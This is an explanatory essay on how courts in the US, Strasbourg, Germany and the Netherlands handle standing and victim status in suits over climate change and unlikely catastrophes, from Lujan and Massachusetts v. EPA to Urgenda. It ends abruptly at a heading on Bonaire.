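# Rights-based climate litigation and the demand for identifiable present victims

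## Who may bring a case: standing, victim status and the bar on public-interest complaints

In rights-based climate litigation, people and associations sue a government, or less often a company, arguing that its part in climate change violates rights protected by a constitution or a human rights treaty. They have brought such suits since 2013. The claimant must usually show standing, which is the right to have a court decide the claim, before a judge considers whether the defendant did wrong.

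Courts commonly ask claimants to show a harm of their own. A harm that threatens everyone, much of it in the future, may therefore leave no one entitled to sue. The first lawsuits over catastrophes that artificial intelligence might cause have faced the same difficulty.

### The test in US federal courts

Article III of the US Constitution gives federal courts power over "Cases" and "Controversies", and judges have derived the rules on standing from those two words. The standard statement comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992). The Endangered Species Act obliges federal agencies to consult the Secretary of the Interior about projects that could endanger listed species. In 1986 the government confined that duty to projects in the United States and on the high seas, and conservation groups sued to restore it for American-funded projects abroad. Justice Antonin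 Scalia, writing for the Court, held that a plaintiff must show three things:

- Injury in fact: a harm to a legally protected interest that is concrete, particular to the plaintiff, and actual or imminent.
- Causation: a link by which the injury is fairly traceable to the defendant, and not to the independent action of someone outside the case.
- Redressability: a likelihood, beyond speculation, that a favourable decision would relieve the injury.

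The groups relied on two members. Joyce Kelly had visited the habitat of the Nile crocodile in Egypt in 1986, and Amy Skilbred had looked for elephants and leopards in Sri Lanka in 1981. Both hoped to go back. When lawyers asked Skilbred for a date, she said that there was a civil war on and that it would not be next year. The U.S. Supreme Court assumed that the projects threatened the animals, but held that what it called "some day" intentions to return did not show imminent harm to the two women. Scalia and three other justices also found no redressability, because the agencies that funded the projects were not parties to the suit and American money covered less than a tenth of the cost of the Sri Lankan project. Justice John Paul Stevens disagreed with the majority about imminence, which he thought depended on how soon the projects would destroy the habitat, not on when the next visitor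 might come.

*Lujan* also made standing "substantially more difficult" to show when the plaintiff complains that the government has failed to regulate someone else, because the result depends on how that third party responds. Many climate suits have this form, since the emissions come largely from drivers, farms and power stations. The burden of proof grows as a case proceeds. General allegations can be enough when a defendant first asks for dismissal, but the plaintiff later needs sworn evidence of specific facts and must prove them at trial.

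Congress had tried to widen access to the courts by allowing "any person" to sue under the Act. The Court held that Congress could not give that right to people who had no concrete injury and whose only complaint was the interest every citizen has in seeing the law obeyed. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote in a separate opinion that the number of people injured does not matter, so long as the person suing is among those injured "in a concrete and personal way". Later climate plaintiffs have relied on this distinction. A flood that ruins ten thousand homes injures every one of those households, but an official's breach of the law is not, by itself, an injury to anyone.

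The U.S. Supreme Court read "imminent" more strictly in *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013). A 2008 law let the government intercept the communications of foreigners abroad without showing probable cause against each target. Lawyers, human rights groups and media organisations sued on the day it was enacted because they believed their foreign contacts were likely targets. An appeals court found an "objectively reasonable likelihood" of interception and let them proceed. The Supreme Court reversed by five votes to four, holding that a threatened injury must be "certainly impending". The plaintiffs' fear rested on five guesses: that the government would target their contacts, use this law rather than another power, get approval from the special surveillance court, succeed in the interception, and pick up the plaintiffs' own conversations.

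The plaintiffs had already spent money on precautions, such as travelling to speak in person, but a plaintiff cannot create standing by paying to avoid an uncertain harm. The Court also rejected their argument that if they could not sue, nobody could. In a footnote, however, the *Clapper* majority acknowledged that the Court had not always required literal certainty and had sometimes accepted a "substantial risk" of harm. It left open whether the two standards differ, because the plaintiffs failed both. On this reasoning, a claimant who fears a future disaster has the weakest case when the fear depends on a series of choices that other people have yet to make.

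### Why Massachusetts could sue over greenhouse gases

In 1999 nineteen private organisations asked the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars. The agency refused in 2003, and Massachusetts and other states joined the challenge. One appeals judge, David Sentelle, would have dismissed the case for lack of standing because the challengers had described something "harmful to humanity at large" rather than a particular injury to themselves. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* the U.S. Supreme Court (2007) held that Massachusetts had standing and that the case could proceed if just one challenger did.

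The majority reached that result by identifying a local injury from a global harm. Sea levels had risen by 10 to 20 centimetres over the twentieth century, and the state owned a substantial part of its coastline, which the sea had begun to submerge. This loss still counted even though the same warming harmed other people. EPA argued that emissions from new American cars contributed too little to matter, and that growth in China and India would outweigh any cut. The majority answered that the US transport sector alone produced more than 6% of the world's carbon dioxide emissions. It was enough that the refusal to regulate contributed to the injury and that a court order would slow the damage, even if the order could not reverse it.

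The U.S. Supreme Court also described the risk of catastrophic harm as remote but "nevertheless real". In a footnote, it cited an appeals court's view that the more drastic the threatened injury, the smaller the increase in risk a plaintiff needs to show. This is among the most useful passages in the judgment for anyone suing over an unlikely disaster, but the footnote is about remedies, and some of the land in the case had already been lost.

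An ordinary citizen would find it hard to rely on Massachusetts v. EPA for two reasons. First, Congress had created a specific right to challenge EPA's refusal to regulate, and someone with such a procedural right need not meet all the normal standards for redressability and immediacy. Second, Massachusetts was a state. The majority gave it "special solicitude" because, on joining the Union, it had given up powers such as negotiating an emissions treaty with China or invading Rhode Island to force emissions cuts. Chief Justice John Roberts, dissenting, accused the majority of devising a new doctrine for states and called the claimed loss of land conjectural.

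The majority did repeat a broader warning from a 1973 decision that if courts turned away injured people because many others are injured too, nobody could challenge the most harmful and widespread government actions. *Clapper* is consistent with this warning, though it can look like a retreat from it. The warning concerns people who are in fact injured, and the plaintiffs in the surveillance case had not shown that they were.

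### Victims under the European Convention

The European Court of Human Rights enforces the European Convention on Human Rights, a treaty among European states. Under Article 34, individuals, groups of people and non-governmental organisations can apply to the court only if they claim to be victims of a breach of Convention rights. Victim status is therefore the court's version of standing for these applicants. Municipalities and regional authorities cannot apply under this article, according to the court's *Practical guide on admissibility criteria* (2026), so a European region losing its coastline could not bring a case there as Massachusetts did at the US Supreme Court.

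The Convention does not allow an *actio popularis*, a complaint that someone brings in the public interest without being personally affected. Auner (2024), in *Legal Standing and Victim Status of Individuals and Associations*, equates the term with "universal public access" to the court. The judges restated the general law at length in the European Court of Human Rights' *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (2024), a case that older Swiss women brought over heatwaves. They recognise three categories of victim:

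- Direct victims are people whom the act or omission has personally and actually affected. The state need not have singled them out.
- Indirect victims suffer from a violation of someone else's rights through a "ricochet effect". They are usually next of kin, such as the parents of a person who died at the hands of the police.
- Potential victims come in two kinds. Some live under a general law that no official has yet applied to them, but belong to a class at risk of being directly affected, or must change their conduct to avoid prosecution. Others fear a violation at some future time.

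The European Court of Human Rights normally examines violations only after they have happened. It makes exceptions for people who fear a future violation only in "highly exceptional circumstances", when there is reasonable and convincing evidence that the violation will probably affect them personally. This test is milder than the American "certainly impending" standard because it requires only likelihood, but it applies as an exception, while the American standard is the ordinary rule. The European court is more generous in that it does not require a victim to have suffered any actual loss.

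General damage to nature has never been enough to give an applicant standing in environmental cases. Judges have considered how severe the harm was, how long it lasted, how closely it was linked to the applicant and sometimes how near the applicant lived to the source. These criteria suit cases about a factory or a waste dump. In climate cases, the European Court of Human Rights found that the class of people with a legitimate interest in ending the danger "could cover virtually anybody", and it set stricter tests for individual applicants.

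### When a danger obliges the state to act

A victim also needs a right that inaction can violate. Article 2 of the Convention protects life, and Article 8 protects private and family life and the home. Both restrain the state from doing harm itself. The Strasbourg judges have also read them as imposing positive obligations, or duties to act to protect those rights. A government must have laws and administration suited to the danger, enforce them in time, and give people the information they need to judge their own risk. It has wide freedom to choose the means, called its margin of appreciation, and the judges do not demand the impossible.

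Article 2 usually applies when there is a real and immediate risk to life, or a "real and imminent" one in the wording of the Swiss judgment. The European Court of Human Rights defines a real risk as a serious, genuine and sufficiently ascertainable threat, and an imminent one as close in both place and time. The article can apply even if nobody has died, and may apply even if nobody has been injured when the activity is dangerous by its nature. The Swiss applicants argued that imminence mattered only for operational duties, such as protecting a particular person from a particular threat, and not for a complaint about inadequate laws. The judges kept the requirement but, because the effects of climate change may be irreversible, loosened it in that context to require only "an element" of material and temporal proximity.

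Article 8 applies at a lower level of danger. In an earlier Georgian case, *Jugheli*, the judges accepted that Article 8 covered air pollution even if the pollution had done no measurable damage to the applicants' health, because it could have made them more vulnerable to illness. In a Ukrainian case, the potential risks from a cemetery close to the applicant's house were enough. The Strasbourg court had therefore accepted complaints about risk before the climate cases, provided that the risk was to a particular household.

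### Suing without a harm of one's own

In a US federal court, an environmental group that sues for its members must show that at least one of them would be directly affected, so *Lujan* depended on the travel plans of two women. Many European legal systems are less strict and grant association standing, which lets an organisation sue for people whose rights are at stake even if it has not been harmed itself. The Aarhus Convention, a treaty on public participation and access to justice in environmental matters, has encouraged this. The European Court of Human Rights cited a 2019 study that found broad standing in thirteen of the then twenty-eight EU member states, and noted that some others, including the Netherlands, had moved to restrict access. Conditions vary by country and include a minimum number of members, years of activity, a presence in the area, or organisational statutes that cover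 environmental protection.

The European Court of Human Rights distinguishes between representing a victim and being one. An association cannot suffer a health injury, so it cannot claim one in its own name, but in special circumstances it can act for people who can. In 2014 the court let a Romanian organisation apply on behalf of a man who had died without authorising anyone to represent him, and ten years later it allowed climate associations to bring cases on a similar basis.

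Public officials, such as state attorneys general, can also sometimes sue without having suffered a personal injury. In 1907 the U.S. Supreme Court heard Georgia's suit against a Tennessee copper company over fumes that crossed the state border. Georgia owned very little of the affected land, but Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes held that a state has an interest of its own in "all the earth and air within its domain". The Court quoted Holmes a century later. American lawyers call such a suit *parens patriae*.

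Some proceedings have no claimant, so nobody has to show harm. For example, the United Nations General Assembly and certain other UN bodies may ask the International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court, for an advisory opinion on a legal question. US federal courts have refused to give advisory opinions since 1792.

### Five questions inside one word

When a court dismisses a case for lack of "standing" or a "victim", it may be ruling on any of several questions, and a claimant can succeed on one but fail on another.

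1. Has harm occurred? It may be present, imminent or only possible. The surveillance plaintiffs in *Clapper* failed mainly here.
2. Is it the claimant's own? In *Lujan* the justices assumed a threat to the animals and dismissed the suit because it had not reached Kelly or Skilbred.
3. Did the defendant cause it? For Massachusetts a contribution was enough. The surveillance plaintiffs could not show which of the government's powers would be to blame.
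4. Can a court relieve it? Partial relief satisfied the majority in the Massachusetts case, while four justices in *Lujan* doubted that an order to one department would change what others did.
5. Is it the court's business? An injured claimant with a workable remedy may still raise a matter that belongs to the legislature. US judges may then decline the case as a political question; in Strasbourg much of the same concern enters later, through the margin of appreciation.

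It is especially easy to confuse whether harm has occurred with whose harm it is, because the phrase "present, identifiable victim" covers both. *Lujan* gives an example of an identifiable claimant whose harm has not yet occurred. A person who lives beside the site of a planned dam may sue over a missing environmental study, although the dam will not be finished for many years and the study might change nothing.

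## Suits over disasters that had not happened: nuclear plants, weapons tests and the particle collider, 1978 to 2010

Between 1978 and 2010, courts in the United States and Europe heard several suits from people who feared disasters that were unlikely but would have been very large, such as a catastrophic accident at a nuclear reactor. The flooding caused by a finished dam, by contrast, is certain. Judges rejected most of the suits, but two groups of American claimants established standing, one because of warm lake water and the other because of a small risk of skin cancer.

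### How warm lakes let neighbours challenge a nuclear accident law

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 to draw private companies into nuclear power. That year the Atomic Energy Commission, then the government's nuclear agency, estimated that a worst-case accident could kill 3,400 people immediately, injure 43,000 and destroy $7 billion of property. The commission based this estimate on a reactor far smaller than the commercial ones built later. Insurers would cover no more than $60 million per plant. The Act therefore limited the compensation for any one accident to $560 million, and Congress promised to take whatever further action it thought necessary if the damage exceeded that limit. *Judges as Statesmen* (1978), a commentary in the *Environmental Law Reporter*, warned that victims of a multibillion-dollar accident might receive ten cents on the dollar or less.

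In 1973 an environmental group, a labour union and 40 people who lived near two planned nuclear plants in North and South Carolina sued the builder, Duke Power, and the federal regulator. They argued that the Price-Anderson Act's limit on liability for nuclear accidents would take their property without due process, contrary to the Fifth Amendment. But the limit would affect nobody until a catastrophic accident happened. An official study put that risk at about one in a million per reactor per year, and *Accidents and Bookies* (1977), a comment on the trial court's ruling, noted that this seemed to make the Act hard to challenge. A court had already dismissed a similar suit from Vermont as not "ripe", meaning that it came too early.

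The U.S. Supreme Court's *Duke Power Co. v. Carolina Environmental Study Group, Inc* (1978) got round the problem in five steps:

1. The justices found an injury in the plants' normal operation. The reactors would warm two nearby lakes and release small amounts of radiation, whether or not an accident ever occurred.
2. They traced this injury to the Act. Industry witnesses had told Congress that they would not build reactors without a limit on liability, and the trial judge had found a "substantial likelihood" that Duke Power could not complete or run the plants without it.
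3. The same finding established redressability. If the Court struck down the Act, the plants would probably close, and the warm water and radiation would stop.
4. The majority did not require any connection between the injury and the legal argument. The neighbours' injury came from everyday pollution, while their argument was about compensation after a disaster. The majority held that only people suing as taxpayers had to show such a connection.
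5. Because the everyday injury was immediate, the case was also ripe.

The majority expressly left open whether the possibility of an accident, or the fear of one, would have been enough for standing. Justice Potter Stewart objected that an interest in the temperature of a lake did not entitle anyone to challenge a law about an "unrelated and as-yet-to-occur major nuclear accident". He thought plaintiffs should not gain standing merely because winning would put the defendant out of existence and incidentally end their injury.

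*Judges as Statesmen* offers an explanation for the detour. The threat of an accident would have matched the constitutional claim exactly, since the limit applied only to accidents, but its low probability might have made the case unripe. The commentary also infers that the majority wanted to remove doubt about a law on which the nuclear industry depended. The Court upheld the limit, partly because an accident large enough to exceed it was an "extremely remote possibility", so the low probability that the neighbours had avoided in arguing for standing counted against them when the justices considered the law itself.

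*Duke Power* is therefore of limited help to people who fear a catastrophe. To rely on it, they must show that the activity they fear also does them some ordinary harm, and that it would probably stop without the law they are challenging.

### A danger "above all, imminent"

In June 1995 France announced that it would resume nuclear tests at Mururoa atoll in French Polynesia. Nineteen people from the surrounding area complained to the European Commission of Human Rights, which at the time screened applications to the European Court of Human Rights. Some had worked on the atoll, and some had illnesses that doctors could not explain. They feared that the new tests would endanger their health and environment.

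The Commission rejected their case, *Tauira v. France*, that December. According to European Sources Online, it ruled that "mere suspicion or conjecture" could not prove a breach of the Convention. It also said it was not its role to judge the scientific reports the applicants had submitted, particularly as French data appeared to contradict them. The applicants therefore needed more than conjecture, but the Commission would not weigh their evidence against the government's.

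Doubts about French information on the tests have persisted. A report discussed on the constitutional law website Verfassungsblog (2025) found systemic underestimation of the health risks from fallout and a lack of openness about crucial information. The report does not establish that the 1995 tests endangered the nineteen applicants, but it is a reason not to let a government's own figures settle such a dispute.

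The Strasbourg court set a demanding test in two Swiss cases. In the first, people from villages four to five kilometres from the Mühleberg nuclear power station opposed an extension of its operating licence. They said the plant had irreparable construction defects, fell short of current safety standards and carried a greater than usual risk of accident. The Swiss government granted the licence, and no court could review its decision. The villagers relied on Article 6 of the Convention, which gives people the right to have a court decide disputes about their civil rights.

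In *Balmer-Schafroth and Others v. Switzerland* (1997), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that the villagers could claim to be victims but held that Article 6 did not apply. The court found that they had not proved the plant exposed them personally to a danger that was serious, specific and, "above all, imminent", so the link between the licence and their right to physical safety was "too tenuous and remote".

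A win would only have given the villagers a hearing in a Swiss court, where a judge could have examined the alleged defects. The majority in effect asked them to prove much of the danger before they could have that hearing. Judge Pettiti, joined by six colleagues, argued in dissent that potential as well as actual victims are entitled to an independent tribunal. Requiring imminent danger also suits reactors badly, because a poorly built plant may be dangerous for decades, while an accident may become imminent only shortly before it begins.

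The European Court of Human Rights kept the test in *Athanassoglou and Others v. Switzerland* (2000). The applicants owned or rented property near the Beznau II reactor, whose operator had applied in 1991 for a licence with no time limit. In 1999, while the reactor was closed for maintenance, the applicants asked the court to keep the reactor closed until its judgment. The judges refused by sixteen votes, with one abstention.

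The Beznau applicants also failed to show a serious, specific and imminent danger to themselves. The majority thought they were complaining less about a particular threat to them than about the dangers of nuclear power in general. Swissinfo reported that the court regarded the use of nuclear power as a policy decision for governments. Both Swiss rulings concerned access to a national court, so neither decided whether an unsafe reactor could violate the right to life.

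### The end of the world in two courts

CERN, the European Organisation for Nuclear Research, built the Large Hadron Collider in a 27-kilometre tunnel near Geneva to smash particles together at very high energies. Before it started up in 2008, a few people feared that it might destroy the Earth, for example by creating a black hole. Physicists answered that cosmic rays cause similar collisions all the time. According to a German summary of the safety findings at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, it would take about a million such colliders to match the number of collisions that nature has already produced on Earth.

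In March 2008, Walter Wagner, a retired nuclear safety officer, and Luis Sancho, a Spanish journalist, sued CERN and several US agencies that had supported the Large Hadron Collider (Zyga 2010, *LHC lawsuit case dismissed by US court*). They filed in Hawaii and complained that the US government had not prepared an environmental impact statement. According to Tan, an editor at a technology law journal, the government answered that the injury was not personal to Sancho, since the collider could harm him only by destroying the whole world. The trial judge dismissed the suit that September.

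In the Ninth Circuit's *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* (2010), three judges required a "credible threat of harm" and found that Wagner had alleged at most "potential adverse consequences". They did not adopt the government's argument about a harm that everyone would share. They added that Wagner would have lost even with a real injury, because a ruling for him would not have stopped the experiments. The United States was only an observer on CERN's council and did not control the collider, and nobody had properly served CERN with the lawsuit. The decision is short and does not set a precedent.

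A German woman took the same fear to her country's constitutional court, relying on the state's duty to protect life. The court rejected her complaint in February 2010 because she had not substantiated it (Bundesverfassungsgericht, 2010). She could not give "a coherent account of how her fears would come about", in the words AFP quoted in *German fails to prove atom-smasher will end world* (2010). The judges also pointed to the overwhelming scientific opinion that the experiments were safe.

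Germany's Federal Constitutional Court required her to give a coherent explanation that dealt with the opposing science and showed at least a conceivable link between the experiments and the harm. She did not have to prove that disaster was likely, but general distrust of the laws of physics was not enough. The court said expressly that a complainant had to meet this standard even when the feared harm was the destruction of the Earth. Otherwise, people could block any research project by issuing a suitable warning about it.

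The Ninth Circuit did not discuss whether a larger harm should lower the burden of proof, or mention the footnote in *Massachusetts v. EPA*, three years earlier, which suggested that a smaller increase in risk might suffice if the injury were more drastic. Such a sliding scale is difficult to apply to the end of the world, because almost any probability above zero would be enough if the harm were large enough. A court would still need some way to tell a small probability from an imaginary one.

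### The arithmetic of a small cancer risk

In *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, accepted a future harm because of its probability. The case concerned methyl bromide, a pesticide that damages the ozone layer and so exposes people to more ultraviolet radiation. An international treaty had largely banned it from 2005, with exemptions for critical uses. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, argued that the EPA had allowed too much new production.

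NRDC's expert predicted that the 2005 exemption would cause more than 10 deaths, 2,000 non-fatal skin cancers and 700 cataracts. The model covered 145 years. In March 2006 the judges assumed that all the deaths would occur in the United States, which had 293 million people, and calculated each person's annual risk of death:

10 deaths ÷ (293 million people × 145 years) = about 1 in 4.2 billion

They then multiplied this risk by NRDC's 490,274 members and by 100 years and got about 0.01 deaths. The D.C. Circuit called the risk minuscule and dismissed the case for lack of standing.

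NRDC asked for a rehearing. EPA's own expert now told the judges that an annual figure was not practical and that they should use the risk over a lifetime. EPA put each person's lifetime risk of non-fatal skin cancer from the rule at 1 in 129,000. The pesticide industry put it at 1 in 200,000. The number of members who would develop cancer was therefore between:

490,274 ÷ 200,000 = about 2.5

490,274 ÷ 129,000 = about 3.8

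In August the same three judges withdrew their first opinion and held that NRDC had standing, since "two to four" of its members would probably get cancer because of the rule. The amount of pesticide had not changed, but the judges now considered non-fatal cancers instead of deaths, and lifetime risk instead of yearly risk. The expert had predicted 200 times as many non-fatal cancers as deaths.

The evidence in the first round already pointed to a similar result. About one in 600 Americans belonged to NRDC, so its members' share of 2,000 cancers would be a little over three. The first opinion obscured this by mistakenly giving the risk of non-fatal skin cancer as 1 in 21 million over 145 years, when its own formula produces that figure for a single year. Over the full 145 years the risk is about 1 in 147,000, which lies between the two lifetime estimates the judges later accepted.

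The D.C. Circuit accepted a statistical inference that some NRDC members would fall ill, although nobody could say which ones. This reasoning seems to favour large organisations. A group with only 500 members facing the same individual risk could expect fewer than 0.004 cases, even though each member would be in as much danger as a member of NRDC.

The judges did not decide how small a risk can be and still support a lawsuit. They expressed no opinion on whether courts should use numbers at all, and they noted that other appeals courts disagreed about whether any measurable increase in danger is enough. In their first opinion, they had urged caution because a risk of 1 in 100 billion is still trivial after it doubles. They had also quoted another judge's warning that accepting any measurable increase would let any citizen sue NASA for not doing enough to stop meteorites.

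NRDC then lost on the merits, because the judges held that later agreements among the treaty's members were political commitments and not enforceable law. But Justice Stephen Breyer cited the decision on the question of risk in 2013, when he dissented from the stricter standard that the majority adopted in *Clapper*.

### Why a cancer risk counted and a meltdown did not

These courts answered different legal questions, so their decisions can be compared only roughly, but the size of the probability does not explain the results. If the chance of a catastrophic accident is one in a million per year, a reactor that runs for 40 years has about a 1 in 25,000 chance of having one. That is five times the lifetime cancer risk in the NRDC case, though an accident would not injure every neighbour. The Supreme Court avoided deciding whether the reactor risk was enough, while the D.C. Circuit accepted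 the smaller cancer risk.

The injuries that gave claimants standing were warmer lakes, small amounts of radiation and non-fatal cancer, not a meltdown or the end of the world, so the severity of the harm does not explain the outcomes either.

Agreement about the physical effects mattered more. Duke Power and the regulator conceded that the plants would release heat and radiation, and EPA's own expert supplied one of the cancer estimates. In the French and collider cases, the parties disputed whether the danger existed at all. The Swiss villagers described real mechanisms but did not persuade the majority that an accident was likely enough or close enough to them.

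The harms that courts accepted were also spread over many people or certain to occur in normal operation. Suppose that, instead of thinning the ozone layer, methyl bromide had created a 1 in 129,000 chance of a single accident that would give every NRDC member cancer. Each member's risk and the average number of cases, 3.8, would be the same. But by far the most likely number of cases would be zero, so the judges could not have inferred that two to four members would fall ill. Greenhouse gases resemble methyl bromide because they add to harms across a whole population. People who sue over climate change can therefore point to injuries that someone will almost certainly suffer, whereas a reactor's neighbours who feared an accident could not.

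## Urgenda and Dutch collective actions: an order won without a named victim, 2013 to 2026

In 2013 the Dutch foundation Urgenda sued the Netherlands, seeking an order to cut the country's greenhouse gas emissions to 40%, or at least 25%, below their 1990 level by the end of 2020. Urgenda won in three courts, and the Supreme Court of the Netherlands (2019) made the order for a 25% cut final. None of the judges had to decide whether climate change had harmed a particular resident.

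### Suing for a whole population

Urgenda sued under Article 3:305a of the Dutch Civil Code, which allows a foundation or association to bring a collective action to protect other people's interests. Those interests must be similar enough to pool, and the organization's articles of association must commit it to promoting them. The organization does not have to show that it has suffered harm, or name anyone who has. The travel plans that decided *Lujan* would not matter in a Dutch collective action.

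By the time the case reached the Supreme Court, Urgenda was suing on behalf of the current residents of the Netherlands. The state objected that the Convention rights to life and to a home and family life belong to individuals and cannot be combined into a right of society. The court disagreed, holding that the residents' interests were similar enough to pool and that pooling them protected people efficiently, especially in environmental cases. It added that the Aarhus Convention guarantees interest groups access to the courts.

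Urgenda had also sued on behalf of 886 individuals. The district court gave them no separate role, and its order did not depend on harm to any of them.

### From accident law to human rights

In June 2015 the district court in The Hague relied on the ordinary civil-law duty of care, which requires people to take reasonable precautions against endangering others. It drew on criteria from a 1965 case in which a café customer fell through a cellar hatch a delivery man had left open. Under those criteria a judge considers how likely an accident is, how serious it would be and how much effort it would take to prevent.

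The judges found that dangerous climate change was a significant possibility unless states cut emissions, and that its effects would be severe. The state had not argued that a cut of 25 to 40% would be an undue burden. The court ordered 25% because it thought anything higher would intrude on the state's discretion.

Human rights had only a supporting role in this first judgment. The district court held that Urgenda was neither a direct nor an indirect victim under Article 34 of the European Convention, and therefore could not rely directly on Articles 2 and 8.

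The Court of Appeal in The Hague upheld the order in October 2018 but rejected that conclusion. It held that Article 34 governs who may apply to the court in Strasbourg, and that Dutch law decides who may sue in the Netherlands. Residents can invoke Articles 2 and 8 directly in the Dutch courts, and Article 3:305a allows a foundation to do so on their behalf. The Court of Appeal therefore based the order on the Convention itself.

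The Supreme Court of the Netherlands agreed. It accepted that Urgenda could not complain to the European Court of Human Rights, since a foundation is not a potential victim of a threat to life, but held that Urgenda could act for residents who were "in fact such victims". The justices still assumed that there were victims, but they treated the population at large as threatened and did not examine anyone's age, health or address. The European court was stricter with individuals in 2024, when it refused to hear the complaints of four Swiss women but heard their association's complaint.

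### A risk can be immediate and decades away

The Dutch government argued that climate change was too general a danger to meet the real and immediate risk test, because its causes and effects are global. It also pointed out that the Convention does not protect the environment as such.

The Supreme Court interpreted an "immediate" risk as one that directly threatens the people concerned, even if the harm may come only in the longer term. It also held that Articles 2 and 8 can protect the population of a whole region, and that a state may have to take preventive measures even when it is uncertain whether the danger will materialise. It therefore made no difference that the worst effects were a few decades off, or that they would affect large parts of the population rather than a specific group. One possible effect was a rise in sea level that could make part of the Netherlands uninhabitable.

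To support this reading, the justices cited three Strasbourg judgments on disasters: a gas explosion at a Turkish landfill, a mudslide in Russia, and a flood after Russian authorities released water from a reservoir. In each case officials already knew of the danger, and at the landfill they had known for years.

These cases only partly support the Dutch reading. They show that a risk can count as immediate long before anything happens, but the landfill could have exploded on any day in those years, whereas the worst effects of warming are well in the future. The three disasters had also happened by the time the Strasbourg judges ruled. The Mühleberg villagers, who sued before any accident, failed to show an imminent danger, although their case was not about the right to life. Strasbourg's 2024 definition of imminence requires some closeness in time and is narrower than the Dutch one.

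The Supreme Court declined to ask the European Court of Human Rights for an advisory opinion, an option it had gained in 2019, saying the answer was clear enough. Both sides had also asked for a judgment before the end of that year because the deadline for the emissions cut was twelve months later.

The Dutch state agreed with Urgenda about the danger, an advantage that the opponents of the particle collider and the French nuclear tests lacked. The parties accepted that current emissions would take thirty to forty years to have their full warming effect, and that an inadequate climate policy would lead to hundreds of thousands of victims in Western Europe alone in the second half of the century. The state did not contest the finding of a serious risk that the current generation would face loss of life or disruption of family life. The judges therefore had to decide what the law required in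 response to an agreed risk, without having to say how strong the evidence must be when a government denies that the risk exists.

### People not yet born

In 2015 the district court accepted that Urgenda's aim of a sustainable society extended to future generations. The Court of Appeal did not need to rely on future generations, because the interests of people already alive were enough to support the whole order. The court considered it plausible that these people, especially the young, would experience the harmful effects of climate change in their lifetimes if the world did not cut emissions enough. The state did not dispute that Urgenda could sue for them.

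The Supreme Court of the Netherlands quoted the UN climate convention, under which states should protect the climate for "present and future generations of humankind", as one source of each country's duty to act. But Urgenda's claim before the court was only on behalf of current residents, so the final judgment does not settle whether a foundation could sue over a danger that would arise only after everyone now alive had died.

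### One country's share of a global problem

The government also argued that Dutch emissions were a tiny share of the world's total and that the extra cut would not measurably affect temperature. In an American court, this would be an argument about redressability. The Dutch justices treated it as a question about the extent of the state's duty and held that the Netherlands had to do "its part".

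They gave several reasons. The climate treaties require every country to act according to its responsibilities and means. General international law treats shared damage similarly, so if several states pollute the same river, each is responsible for its own discharge. If a small share were an excuse, almost any country could use it, and none could be held to account. The Supreme Court of the Netherlands also relied on the idea of a carbon budget, the amount of greenhouse gas the world can still emit before it passes a given temperature. Each tonne a country avoids emitting leaves more of the budget, so "no reduction is negligible".

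The Court of Appeal had added that Urgenda could not bring every other country before a Dutch court, so there would be no effective legal remedy if each state could wait for the rest.

The appeal judges dealt less convincingly with the "waterbed effect". Large emitters in the European Union must hold tradable allowances, and the government argued that if Dutch companies used fewer, companies in other member states could use more. The judges replied that other EU countries had their own duty to cut emissions and might well do as much as the Netherlands. But companies can buy spare allowances whatever their governments intend. The reply shows why the Netherlands remained responsible for its share, but not that every Dutch cut would lower the European total.

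### Where the 25% came from

A duty to do one's part is hard to enforce unless a court can say how large that part is. The Dutch judges took their figure from a 2007 report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate science. The report described a scenario with a good chance of keeping warming to 2°C, in which atmospheric greenhouse gases would not exceed 450 parts per million in 2100. To achieve this, developed countries would have to cut their emissions by 25 to 40% from 1990 levels by 2020, and by 80 to 95% by 2050.

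The Supreme Court of the Netherlands acknowledged that the range was not legally binding. It gave the range legal effect through a method that the Strasbourg court uses to interpret the Convention, which allows judges to consider non-binding texts if they express "common ground" among states. Governments had repeated the range, or referred to it, at successive climate conferences from Bali in 2007 to Paris in 2015.

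The scenario's range was for developed countries as a group. The government said the range therefore did not bind the Netherlands individually, but gave no reason why a rich country with high emissions per person should do less than the group. It also argued that the panel's next report had superseded the range. But that report had no targets for 2020, and most of its scenarios for limiting warming relied on later removing carbon dioxide from the air, which no existing technology could do on the necessary scale.

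The dispute was over a fairly narrow band of figures. The main ones, all for 2020 and compared with 1990, were:

- 20%: the EU-wide target that the Netherlands adopted after 2011
- 23%: the cut that the Netherlands was expected to achieve when the appeal court ruled, within a margin of 19 to 27%
- 25%: the bottom of the scientific range, and the court's order
- 28%: the point for 2020 on the straight line that the state had used to set its target for 2030
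- 30%: the Dutch government's own target until 2011
- 40%: the top of the range, and Urgenda's first request

The government's own record badly damaged its case. In 2009 a minister had told parliament that developed countries needed to cut emissions by 25 to 40% to keep the 2°C goal credible. The state later lowered its target without offering a scientific justification. In court it said it could catch up by cutting faster after 2020 but did not explain how, and it accepted that delay makes the necessary cuts steeper and more expensive.

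States had deliberately kept their conference decisions non-binding, for political reasons that the Supreme Court recognised. Judges who use those decisions to define a human right arguably give them a force that the negotiators withheld. The justices limited this problem by treating 25% as a bare minimum and letting the state justify a slower course, which it failed to do. They also said that courts should set such a minimum only in clear-cut cases. A claimant who fears another kind of disaster would need a similar standard for how much government action is enough, and few risks have had a target that governments endorsed for most of a decade.

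### An order that left the means to the government

The state's last argument was that emissions policy belongs to elected politicians. Dutch courts may not order parliament to pass a law with particular content, partly because such a law would also bind people who had no part in the case. The government argued that the order broke this rule because reaching 25% would require new legislation.

The Supreme Court of the Netherlands held that a court may order the state to reach a goal if the order leaves the means open. The government could close power stations, tax fuel or choose other measures, with or without new laws. The justices agreed that government and parliament have wide discretion over emissions. But the Dutch Constitution requires judges to apply the European Convention, so courts may check whether politicians have stayed within the Convention's limits. The justices called the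 situation exceptional because the state itself accepted that the threat was real and that action was urgent.

The state narrowly met the order, with Dutch emissions in 2020 about 25% below the 1990 level. The government had closed a coal-fired power station in Amsterdam ahead of schedule, but the pandemic and a mild winter also reduced energy use. The result lies within the margin forecast in 2018, so it is hard to tell how much of the cut the judgment caused.

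### Bonaire: the islanders refused, Greenpeace admitted

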